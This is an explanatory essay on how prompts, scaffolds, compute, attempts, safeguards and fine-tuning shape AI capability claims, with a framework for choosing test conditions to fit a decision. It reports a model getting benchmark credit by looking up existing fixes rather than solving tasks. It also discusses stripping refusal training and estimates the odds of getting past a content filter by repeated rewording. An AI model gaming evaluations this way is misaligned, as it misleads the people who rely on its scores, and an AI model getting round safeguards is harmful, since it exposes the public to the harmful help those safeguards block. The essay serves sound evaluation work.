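# Matching the Conditions Behind an AI Capability Claim to the Decision It Informs

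## What the word "can" leaves unsaid in a capability claim

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task to a certain standard, for example that it can find flaws in software or draft a contract that a lawyer would accept. Companies use these claims to advertise products, and governments rely on them to decide which systems need safeguards. Whether a claim is true depends heavily on how people run the system, including the wording of the request, the software around the model, the computing budget and the number of tries. Speakers usually leave these details out, so the same sentence can be true under the conditions one person has in mind and false under those another person assumes.

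The claim "GPT-5.4 can find this software flaw" leaves out how much code the model was shown. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited, without human help, a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, a free operating system. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning products, tested five other models on the same code with a plain request to find the vulnerability. When GPT-5.4, then a leading OpenAI model, was shown the whole file, it identified the faulty function (a single block of code) and the rounding step involved in the flaw in two of eight runs, and missed the flaw in the other six. When it was shown only the faulty function, it succeeded in all eight. A buyer who plans to give the model whole files should therefore give a different answer about what GPT-5.4 can do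 than a buyer whose own software already picks out suspicious functions.

### Lewis and Kratzer on "can"

Philosophers and linguists have a standard explanation of how this happens. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, David Lewis (1976) imagined a man named Tim who travels back to 1920 and, in 1921, lies in wait to shoot his own grandfather. Tim can do it, because he has a fine rifle, long training and a clear line of fire, but he also cannot, because Grandfather lived on for decades. Lewis argued that both conclusions are true because "can" is equivocal. Saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and context determines which facts, though sometimes not well enough.

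Lewis illustrates this with language. An ape can't speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can, in the sense that his larynx and nervous system allow it. But he never learned Finnish, so he can't speak it once that fact is also held fixed. Holding more facts fixed can rule out possibilities but never add them, so a speaker who holds few fixed will find that a great deal "can" happen. Lewis allowed a speaker to use either the narrower or the wider set of facts, but advised choosing one.

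Angelika Kratzer's *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* (1977) gave the idea a general form. Its preliminary definitions make both words relative to a set of background propositions, F. Something must be so if it follows logically from F, and can be so if it is compatible with F. Depending on F, the same two words cover what the law permits, what the evidence leaves open or what somebody's body allows. Kürthy, Del Prete and Barlassina treat Kratzer's theory as well established and use it to argue that "must" implies "can".

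Maier and Kikkert set out the common template for abilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025). A person has the ability to do something if and only if the person does it in some possible situation that satisfies "condition C". The template is incomplete until someone specifies C. In their example, a thief has taken Jane's bike. She can ride a bike if C covers only stable facts about her, but not if C also covers the theft. According to Lewis and Kratzer, context determines C, so one template can handle both readings.

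### Objections to the compatibility account

Compatibility is a very weak requirement. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, since supposing both produces no contradiction. Speaking Finnish is also compatible with Trump being President, but it would be absurd to conclude that anyone can speak Finnish relative to that fact. So the account needs to limit which facts count and link them more tightly to the act.

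Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, press a related point against the refined version of the theory, which they call the orthodox account. It reads:

"S can do A" is true in world w if and only if S does A in at least one world in BEST(h, g, w).

Here h supplies the circumstances to hold fixed, g ranks the possibilities that remain, and BEST is the set of top-ranked ones. One such world is enough. Now suppose Jo needs a bullseye to win a game of darts, and Jo's small child Susie, who hardly ever hits the board, cries that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Some possible world compatible with Susie's build and the local circumstances has the dart landing in the middle. The orthodox account therefore makes the claim plainly true, and it isn't plainly true. (Mandelkern and colleagues don't think it is plainly false either.)

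They argue that the problem can't be fixed by counting only normal worlds, in which Susie wouldn't hit a bullseye. Susie is a small child, and her saying "The world is everything that is the case" would be at least as odd as her hitting a bullseye, yet she can say it because she speaks English. The two cases differ in her control over the outcome. On their account, someone can do a thing if there is an action practically available to them that would result in their doing it if they tried. An ability claim is then a kind of guarantee about what would happen if the person tried.

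That guarantee is strict for a specific ability, which concerns one act at one time, such as hitting the bullseye on this throw. Mandelkern and colleagues loosen it for a generic ability, which concerns a kind of act with no time attached, by requiring only that the person have a suitable action available in a suitable proportion of normal situations. Both "suitable" and "normal" vary with context. When we say George can make great ratatouille, the normal situations are ones in which he has the ingredients and the pans. When we say the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a certain kind of difficult shot, a success rate of one half may be enough. Most capability claims about AI are generic because they concern a kind of task, such as finding flaws, rather than a single attempt. Anyone relying on such a claim therefore needs to know what counts as a normal situation for the model and what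 proportion of successes is enough.

The same paper points out an ambiguity in Lewis's example. "John can speak Greek" may mean that, in normal situations, John can do something that amounts to speaking Greek. It may also mean that John can do something now, namely study, after which he would normally speak it. Statements about AI models have the same two readings, because a developer can train a finished model further. "This model can write working exploits" might describe the model as it is now, or what it could do after a few more weeks of training.

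A different objection is that if "can" is relative to a set of facts, nobody gets an answer. Garrett quotes the philosopher James Van Cleve on a man menaced by a crocodile: relative to some facts he can escape, relative to others he can't, and on Lewis's theory "that would be the end of the matter". Garrett replies that Lewis would concede the point, since Lewis holds that there is no absolute "can". That seems right, but less alarming than Van Cleve makes it sound, because people lack an answer only when they ask the question without a purpose. The man wants to get away now, and that purpose determines which facts matter: the distance, the state of his legs and the speed of the crocodile.

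### The open slot in claims about AI

Carried over to AI, the orthodox analysis comes out as follows. A model M can do a task T if and only if there is some set of background conditions B under which M reliably does T. With p(M, T, B) for the model's success rate on T under B, and r for the rate that counts as reliable, this is:

M can do T ⇔ there is a B such that p(M, T, B) ≥ r.

The word "reliably" excludes a program that prints random characters. Such a program will, extremely rarely, print a correct proof, but no setting makes it do so at a respectable rate. Requiring reliability also resolves an old puzzle from Anthony Kenny, which Maier and Kikkert retell in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kenny could pick from a pack, on request, a card that was either red or black, but could not pick a red one on request, nor a black one. That combination would be impossible if a single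 possible success were enough for ability, but it makes sense if ability requires success across a whole set of situations.

The formula doesn't specify which conditions "some" covers. With no restriction, it covers even a prompt that contains the answer, and any model that can copy text will then succeed. The FreeBSD case comes close to this. In Semgrep's account, models reliably find the flaw once the prompt describes how that particular flaw works, which is information nobody has before finding it. Under a tight restriction, however, a failure caused by a clumsy prompt or a short time limit counts as an inability of the model. Whether a model "can" do a task therefore depends on which conditions the speaker counts.

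*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A failed test by itself is therefore weak evidence that the system lacks the capability, since the test may have failed to bring it out.

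Another response is to treat a capability as a hidden quantity in the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) takes this approach, following a tradition in psychological measurement. Performance comes from the interaction between the system's level of capability and the difficulty of each item. On this view, GPT-5.4 has one level of skill at finding flaws, and a whole file is simply a harder item than a single function. The view is attractive because it could allow predictions about tasks nobody has tested yet. It also answers a worry about context raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which is that it seems wrong for what somebody is able to do to depend on the interests of whoever is talking.

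But the hidden quantity has to be estimated from actual runs, each with a prompt, a budget and perhaps some tools. An estimate from runs with a web browser describes the model together with the browser. Speakers' interests don't change how often GPT-5.4 succeeds under each set of conditions. They only determine which of those facts a speaker is reporting with the word "can". A speaker who counts success under any suitable conditions is talking about general capability, while one who counts only success under the conditions of a particular product is talking about deployment-specific capability.

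### What the conditions are

From here on, "conditions" means everything outside the model's weights that affects a test result. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. This boundary is partly a convention, since people who use a model through a company's website always get it with hidden instructions and filters attached, and to them the whole package is "the model".

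The prompt is the text the model receives, including the task, instructions for doing it and any worked examples or background material. Semgrep's whole-file and single-function tests differed in how much code the prompt contained. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it memory, repeated turns and tools such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a debugger. It lets the model open files, run a program, read the error message and try again. A model that answers one request with no tools has essentially no scaffold.

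Two further conditions concern how much computation the model may use. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much text a model may produce in working towards an answer. The number of attempts is how many times it may start afresh on the same task. Evaluators report the effect of attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

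pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose GPT-5.4's true success rate on the whole FreeBSD file is the one in four that Semgrep observed. Then pass@1 is 25%, pass@4 is about 68% and pass@8 is about 90%. The same model usually fails on a single attempt but nearly always succeeds at least once in eight. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell the good attempt from the bad ones, for instance by checking whether the supposed flaw crashes the program.

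Safeguards are measures such as refusal training and content filters that stop a model from giving harmful help. A filter sits outside the model's weights, so an evaluator can switch it off if the developer permits. Refusal training is in the weights, so it can't be switched off the same way. Evaluators instead remove its effect with a special prompt or more training, or test an earlier version of the model.

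Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. It changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model is strictly a different system, and a claim that relies on fine-tuning should name it as part of the system. Such a claim uses "can" as in "John can speak Greek" when it means that John could speak Greek after taking lessons.

Elicitation is the work people do after a model's main training to get it to show what it can do at the level a test calls for. This can include rewriting prompts, building a scaffold or fine-tuning. Under-elicitation is testing with less skill, budget or tooling than the people the result is about would use. A bare prompt may therefore be right for a question about office workers, but it under-elicits for a question about professional security researchers.

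### A five-part form

A complete capability claim has five parts: the system, the task, the standard of success, the conditions, and how widely the claim applies across those conditions. Most claims state only the system and the task, leaving readers to guess the rest. The table below lists all five parts for the FreeBSD tests. The last row comes from Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published the same month by AISLE, the security company Fort founded.

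| Short claim | System | Task | Standard | Conditions | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5.4 can find the flaw" (Semgrep) | GPT-5.4 | Find the flaw in one function | Right function and rounding step, as main finding | Plain prompt, one attempt per run | This setting only: 8 of 8 runs |
| "GPT-5.4 usually misses the flaw" (Semgrep) | GPT-5.4 | Find the flaw in a whole file | Same | Same | This setting only: 2 of 8 runs |
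| "Small models can find the flaw" (Fort) | Eight models, the smallest using 3.6 billion parameters at a time | Assess one function for vulnerabilities | Reports the memory overflow | One request with background on the code, no tools | This setting only: 8 of 8 models |

The table puts the amount of code under "task", but it could equally go under "conditions", with "find the flaw" as a single task that evaluators posed in two ways. Someone who thinks of capability as a hidden quantity will prefer to call the amount of code "difficulty". Any of these labels works as long as the information appears somewhere.

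The standard for success deserves as much scrutiny as the test conditions. Semgrep's top grade for this flaw required the model to identify the size limit or the 304-byte overflow. GPT-5.4 never earned that grade in either setting, so its 8 of 8 becomes 0 of 8 under the stricter standard. The lower standard is easier to meet in the single-function test than it looks, because half of it is naming the right function and the testers supplied only one.

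People most often forget the range of settings a claim covers. A claim may be about one exact setting, at least one among many, most that occur in ordinary use, or all of them. Kittle's distinction between local and global abilities, which Maier and Kikkert explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns this range. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court with hardly any wind has a local ability, while one who can serve in nearly any weather has a more global one. "Can serve" describes both players, so a club choosing a team for a windy island would want to know in which conditions each player can serve.

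The range of conditions matters even more for denials. If "can" means "does so reliably under at least one admissible set of conditions", then "cannot" means "does so reliably under none". One good setup is enough to establish the positive claim, but no finite list of failed setups proves the negative one. Even within a single setup, a few failures don't rule out rare successes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the FreeBSD flaw in all eight of its whole-file runs. A model with a true success rate of 10% would do that 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43), and eight straight misses are strong evidence only against rates above about 30%. The runs support the claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw eight times with this prompt, but showing that it cannot find the flaw would take much more work, including a serious attempt at elicitation.

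### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about conditions

People who argue over a capability claim may disagree about what happens under agreed conditions, or they may agree about every result but have different conditions in mind. Both kinds of disagreement occurred in the argument over Mythos, and participants often mistook one for the other.

Fort reported that eight out of eight small, cheap models detected the FreeBSD flaw, but said the tests began after somebody had isolated the relevant function. They therefore did not show that such models could discover and exploit the flaw from start to finish. Discussion of the result soon dropped this condition. A LessWrong discussion was titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, and The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, presented the two results as conflicting, although the article itself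 noted that the new tests did not dispute the model's overall performance. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people cited the AISLE result far beyond what Fort had claimed for it. Anthropic's claim was about finding a flaw in a large body of code, while Fort's was about recognising one in a function that had already been isolated. Both claims can be true, and more runs of either test would not have resolved the disagreement.

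Other parts of the argument were about facts. Semgrep described AISLE's prompts as giving away how the flaw worked. Fort described them as giving the function and some context, including that a certain length value comes from a network packet. Fort published the transcripts, so anyone can check. Another reader, Chase Brower, reported that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the fixed code. Fort then ran six models three times each on the fixed code. Only one was right every time, and three raised a false alarm on every run.

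Even after both sides state their conditions, a factual question often remains. Fort defends the single-function test by arguing that a well-designed scaffold would isolate the function anyway. Semgrep replies that discovering a flaw is far harder than checking one somebody else found, though its own team also got better results when conventional software first narrowed the search. They still need to know how many harmless functions the narrowing step would pass along with the faulty one, and how many of those the model would flag. A model that calls repaired code dangerous three times out of three would give its users many false alarms, however well it scores on the function already known to be faulty.

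## How much results change with prompts, tools, compute and training

Some of the most careful recent measurements concern the computing budget, which evaluators count in tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to study the effect of allowing far more tokens than usual in cybersecurity tests.

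For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which it published in March 2026, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps in which the model acts and sees the result. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds five or six points, and the next doubling would take another 50 million tokens. Many people could afford a run at AISI's limit, which cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

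A low token limit lowers results most on long tasks. AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in step with the time a skilled person would need: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, as the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

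The gains vary much more outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five other benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual published budget range and the study's higher limit.

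| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
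| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because the usual budgets there are already large. Budgets still matter in programming, since AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps most when a model can search, use tools and check its own work, though they say HealthBench results might change with a different scaffold. Their FrontierMath result is less certain than the table suggests, because it rests on twelve problems and the models differed widely.

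### Many attempts, and knowing which one worked

For one task, pass@k depends only on the success rate of a single attempt. A benchmark has many tasks, so its pass@k is an average:

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k],

where N is the number of tasks and pᵢ is the chance of solving task i in one attempt. Two models with the same pass@1 can then differ greatly at pass@10. Suppose one model has an even chance on every task, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt. With ten, the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%.

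Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. McFadyen and colleagues kept the total token budget fixed and compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones. Splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. More attempts don't help much if each is too short to make progress, and on FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

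How much a user gains from extra attempts depends on how well they can recognise a right answer. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and tries ten times, there is a 65% chance that at least one answer is right. A user with a perfect test, such as checking whether a program runs correctly, therefore has a 65% chance of getting a right answer. A user who has no test and picks an answer at random is right 10% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. If a user's test passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in five, and they take the first answer that passes, their chance of getting a right one is about 34%.

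McFadyen and colleagues measured something close to this by letting models submit repeatedly within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. Even the 9-point gain overstates the models' performance, because the scoring credited any correct submission, whether or not the model had settled on it. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

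Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, a success costs $200 on average. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first falls as the token budget per run grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

### Scaffolds, tools and providers

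Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, kept the models and questions fixed and changed the scaffold. GAIA's questions are meant for a general assistant and call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models each had three tries at 139 questions with three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop of reasoning and action, the second wrote a full plan before acting, and the third had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on these questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most of the Anthropic models.

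The 28 points partly reflect a difference in tools, because the simple loop had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Extended reasoning might also have made up for some of what the simple loop lacked, but Starace switched it off.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found much smaller differences in success. They ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks, and pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A wasteful scaffold may therefore barely lower the pass rate in a test with a generous token budget but fail badly under a tight one.

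The model provider's software can also affect the result. In Starace's experiment, a defect in that software stopped about a fifth of Opus's runs on the harder questions with the two more elaborate scaffolds. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as failures shrinks it to 14 points. On the easier questions the defect had the opposite effect, and excluding the affected runs cut the gap from 13 points to 3. An evaluator who hadn't looked into the failed runs would have got the size of the scaffold effect wrong at both difficulty levels.

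Tools with the same name may differ between providers. Starace's search tool used each provider's own search service where one existed. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one scaffold for every model and also documents the hardware, since infrastructure may affect coding results. Neither source compares the same model served by two different companies.

### Prompts, reasoning effort and further training

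Changing the prompt can matter as much as any of this, as it did when Semgrep showed GPT-5.4 one function instead of a whole file. But that change supplied information, and the effect of wording alone is harder to determine. In *Frontier Lag*, a study of how far published tests trail the best available systems, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found no direct comparison of plain and step-by-step prompts on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They estimated from older tests of mathematics and reasoning that a plain prompt achieves about 87% of the score of a step-by-step prompt.

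More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens each time the scaffold called a model, because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had peaked there in earlier tests. Their larger budgets allowed more calls, which let a model try something, see the result and change course.

Researchers had found large gains from work done after training even before models could make good use of such long runs. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed tools, prompting, scaffolds, selection among several answers and the generation of new training data. They compared these techniques by estimating how much more computation in the original training would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold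 increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people with far less money than the developer could pay for it.

In 2024 the independent evaluator METR measured the same effect in AI agents. According to Gringras and Salahshoor's summary of that work, results differed much more between a careful and a naive setup than between successive versions of a model. Starace cites a later example from Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The source of the gains has since shifted. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models generally gained less than older ones from many separate attempts, and often made better use of one long attempt.

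### Multiplying the losses

Tests often fall short in several ways at once. If nine shortcomings each leave a model with 90% of its performance, and the losses are independent, 0.9⁹, or about 39%, remains. Gringras and Salahshoor apply this reasoning to SWE-Bench Verified. They start from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored with maximum reasoning and a good scaffold, then downgrade the setup nine times. Each row of the table gives the fraction of the previous score that remains.

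| Downgrade | Score after (%) | Fraction kept | Does the model change too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 72.5 | 0.90 | Yes, to Opus 4 |
| Lower product tier | 63.7 | 0.88 | Yes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weaker scaffold | 33.6 | 0.53 | Yes, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| No tools (stand-in) | 23.2 | 0.69 | Yes, to GPT-4o |
| Older version | 16.7 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Different model family | 15.0 | 0.90 | Yes |
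| Plain prompt | 13.0 | 0.87 | No |
| One answer instead of a vote among several | 11.7 | 0.90 | No |
| Small budget | 10.5 | 0.90 | No |

Multiplying the fractions gives 0.13, or 13% of the starting score. The paper's chart of the same calculation ends slightly lower, at about 12% of the starting score (a final score of 9.9%).

Gringras and Salahshoor present this as an illustration, and it doesn't isolate the effect of poor test conditions on one model. Only the first three steps use direct measurements on this benchmark, and all three also involve a change of model. The "no tools" step compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, both of which had tools. Only the last three steps keep the model the same, and together they would cut Opus 4.6's score by about 30%, from 80.8% to about 57%. A poor setup probably lowers the score by more than that, since reasoning and scaffolds matter too, but the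 calculation can't show how much more.

The assumption of independence is a separate problem, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, and it can produce errors in either direction. If long reasoning and a good scaffold can each make up for the lack of the other, removing one lowers performance only a little, but removing both lowers it far more than multiplying the two separate effects suggests. Multiplying can also exaggerate the loss, because a token limit may matter only when a scaffold keeps the model working for hours, and so have no effect without that scaffold. Only testing the combinations on one model can show how the effects interact.

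### Where extra effort stops helping

Extra tokens don't help a model that doesn't notice an early mistake. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares how spending relates to success on two security benchmarks. On Cybench, which tests attacking skills, success rises with the budget. On BOTS v1, which tests the investigation of attacks through computer logs, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score while spending less than some weaker models. The extra spending on BOTS v1 often went to more searches after the model had missed the crucial field or step.

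*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI agents that train other models. One kind of agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the baseline. The extra tokens improved results on easier benchmarks, mostly early on. On harder benchmarks, the agent kept refining its initial strategy when it needed a different one. METR (2026) believes that on most tasks today, an AI agent's gains from further spending diminish sooner than a person's.

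An evaluator's effort can also make a score too high. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks, each prompt has a true success rate of 50%, and the results vary independently. The best prompt will score about 59% by chance, but only about 50% on new tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore asks researchers to properly handle differences between the tasks they tune on and those they test on, and to avoid leaking answers from one set to the other.

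Tools can also leak answers. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) describes an audit of 731 SWE-Bench Pro transcripts by a researcher at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix from the code's public history. Removing that history and the internet connection lowered its score by 14 points. If the original score was above about 22%, failing every task it had looked up would have lowered the score by more than 14 points, so the model could apparently solve some of those tasks unaided. The lower score is more useful to a company whose bugs nobody has fixed yet.

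### How a claim ages

A capability claim can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost $10 on average. At that rate, 2 million tokens cost roughly 40 cents, and in AISI's illustration they give a 5% chance of success. If the price per token fell to one twenty-fifth, the same 40 cents would buy 50 million tokens, which give a 30% chance. A better scaffold has a similar effect, either by solving more tasks or by using fewer tokens on each.

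Even when computing is cheap, using more of it to run an older model will not always bring that model up to the level of a newer one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation when the model is used. It also finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it covers.

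Claims that a model can't do something go out of date fastest. "This model solved 30% of the tasks with 50 million tokens" stays true as a record of a test, but "this model can't do these tasks for less than a dollar" may be false within a year. The model behind a name can also change. Starace could not pin the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro to a fixed snapshot, so a later test under the same name might test a different model.

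## Choosing test conditions from the decision at hand

The same model can have very different success rates under different conditions. All of these rates are accurate, but none is right for every purpose. People usually ask what a model can do because they have a decision to make, and they can use that decision to work out which rate they need. A manager who wants to give a model to office staff should find out how well it will work for those staff, with the settings, tools and money they will have.

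### The argument

The reasoning has four premises:

1. People ask what a model can do in order to make a decision, such as whether to buy it, release it or restrict it.
2. How well the decision turns out depends on what certain people or systems then do with the model. Call them the actor.
3. The actor controls some conditions, such as the wording of a request, and has to accept others, such as a filter that the provider runs.
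4. A test result shows what the actor will achieve only if the test conditions resemble the actor's, or if somebody knows how to correct for the difference.

A test should therefore vary the conditions that the actor controls and fix the rest at the level the actor will face.

Some people ask about capability with no customer or attacker in mind. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a new training method improves a model's arithmetic. The researcher still has to decide whether to accept a hypothesis, but controls nearly all the test conditions and should choose them to isolate the effect of the training method.

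People don't always change the conditions they control, so an evaluator needs to know how hard the actor will try as well as what the actor is free to change. Most office workers could write a longer prompt but few will bother, while someone determined to break into a network will try whatever might work.

The person making the decision is often not the actor, and may control things that the actor can't. For example, Anthropic chooses the filters on its products, and its users can't change them. If Anthropic is deciding whether to add a filter, it should run the test both with and without one to measure how much difference the filter makes.

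Some differences between test conditions and intended use are easier to correct for than others. Success in AISI's cybersecurity tasks rose fairly steadily with the token budget, so an evaluator could estimate the result at a budget between two tested ones. Scaffolds don't fall on a numeric scale like this, so a buyer whose scaffold wasn't tested would have to run a new test.

### From the decision to the test

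Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot that would summarise referral letters for its clerks. Before testing it, the hospital should write down what it is deciding. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators with limited resources to start by settling what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. If the hospital has already signed the contract and no result would make it cancel, the test isn't worth paying for.

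The next step is to identify who would use the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* notes that developers and regulators use these tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks. The hospital needs to consider only its clerks, but a regulator may have to consider anyone who could get hold of the model.

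The test conditions also depend on what the clerks can change. The same paper lists the background conditions of a test: the method of access, configuration settings, tools, the computing budget and, where relevant, the hardware. The clerks will use the provider's app, with no extra tools and with settings locked by the hospital's IT department, so they control only what they type. A good test would therefore use requests that real clerks wrote, including careless ones, and keep everything else as the IT department has set it.

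The next conditions are budget and period of use, which can rule out a model despite an impressive result. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, examines how Claude Fable 5.2 came to lead an index of model performance from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and took more than four minutes to begin its answer. That could be acceptable to a law firm that processes documents overnight, but not to a clerk with a queue of letters. The hospital also has to consider how long it will rely on the result. Over a two-year contract, the provider may change the model or its default settings, so the hospital should plan to test again.

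The last step is to say how the claim ranges over the conditions. Let A be the set of setups within the actor's reach, a be any one of them, and f be the conditions that other people fix. As before, p is the success rate of model M on task T, and r is the rate that counts as reliable. "M can do T" may then mean any of the following:

- At least one setup works: the highest value of p(M, T, a, f) for any a in A is at least r.
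- The average is good enough: Σ w(a) × p(M, T, a, f) ≥ r, where w(a) is the share of use that takes place with setup a.
- One fixed setup works: p(M, T, a₀, f) ≥ r, where a₀ is the setup the actor will use.

The "at least one" reading suits an actor who will search for the best setup and can recognise it. The average suits a large group of people with different habits, such as the clerks. The single setup suits a company that will build a model into a product and then leave it unchanged. The highest value is never lower than the average, so a model may pass on the "at least one" reading and fail on the average, but not the reverse. For a few products, such as one that gives emergency instructions, a buyer might reasonably require that every permitted setup works.

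### General capability, deployment-specific capability and masking

In these terms, general capability is the "at least one" reading with A expanded to include every suitable setup, even those that no current customer could arrange. For deployment-specific capability, f stays as the provider set it for one particular product, and only the conditions left to the user vary.

Suppose a content filter catches every harmful answer before it reaches the user. The product then can't give harmful help, but the model behind the filter still can, and it would do so as soon as the company switched the filter off. Philosophers call this masking. For example, a wine glass packed in foam is just as fragile as an unpacked one, even though it doesn't break when it falls.

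Someone deciding whether the public may safely use this product needs only the deployment-specific answer. The general answer matters when the decision involves people who can get around the filter, such as the company's own engineers or a thief who copies the weights. Real filters also miss some harmful requests. If a filter misses one in a hundred, and each rewording is an independent chance, someone who tries a hundred rewordings has a 63% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), unless the provider notices and closes the account.

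Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the weights, so the model might have lost the capability or might only have stopped showing it. The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the capability helps show which happened. If a small amount is enough, the training probably only masked the capability. If it takes as much data and compute as teaching the skill to a model that never had it, it makes more sense to say the training removed it.

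A product can also have a capability that its model lacks in general. Suppose a shop's chatbot has memorised the answers to the 200 questions its menu allows, but couldn't answer new questions of the same kind. It can still answer everything the shop's customers are able to ask. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* stresses that tests should fit the system's domain, use and audience, and reflect how real users interact with it. By that standard, the 200 questions are the right test for the shop but a poor one for a company that plans to use the same model elsewhere.

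### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 9, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. A member of the public and an approved security company may therefore reach different conclusions about what the model can do in cybersecurity, although both use the same weights.

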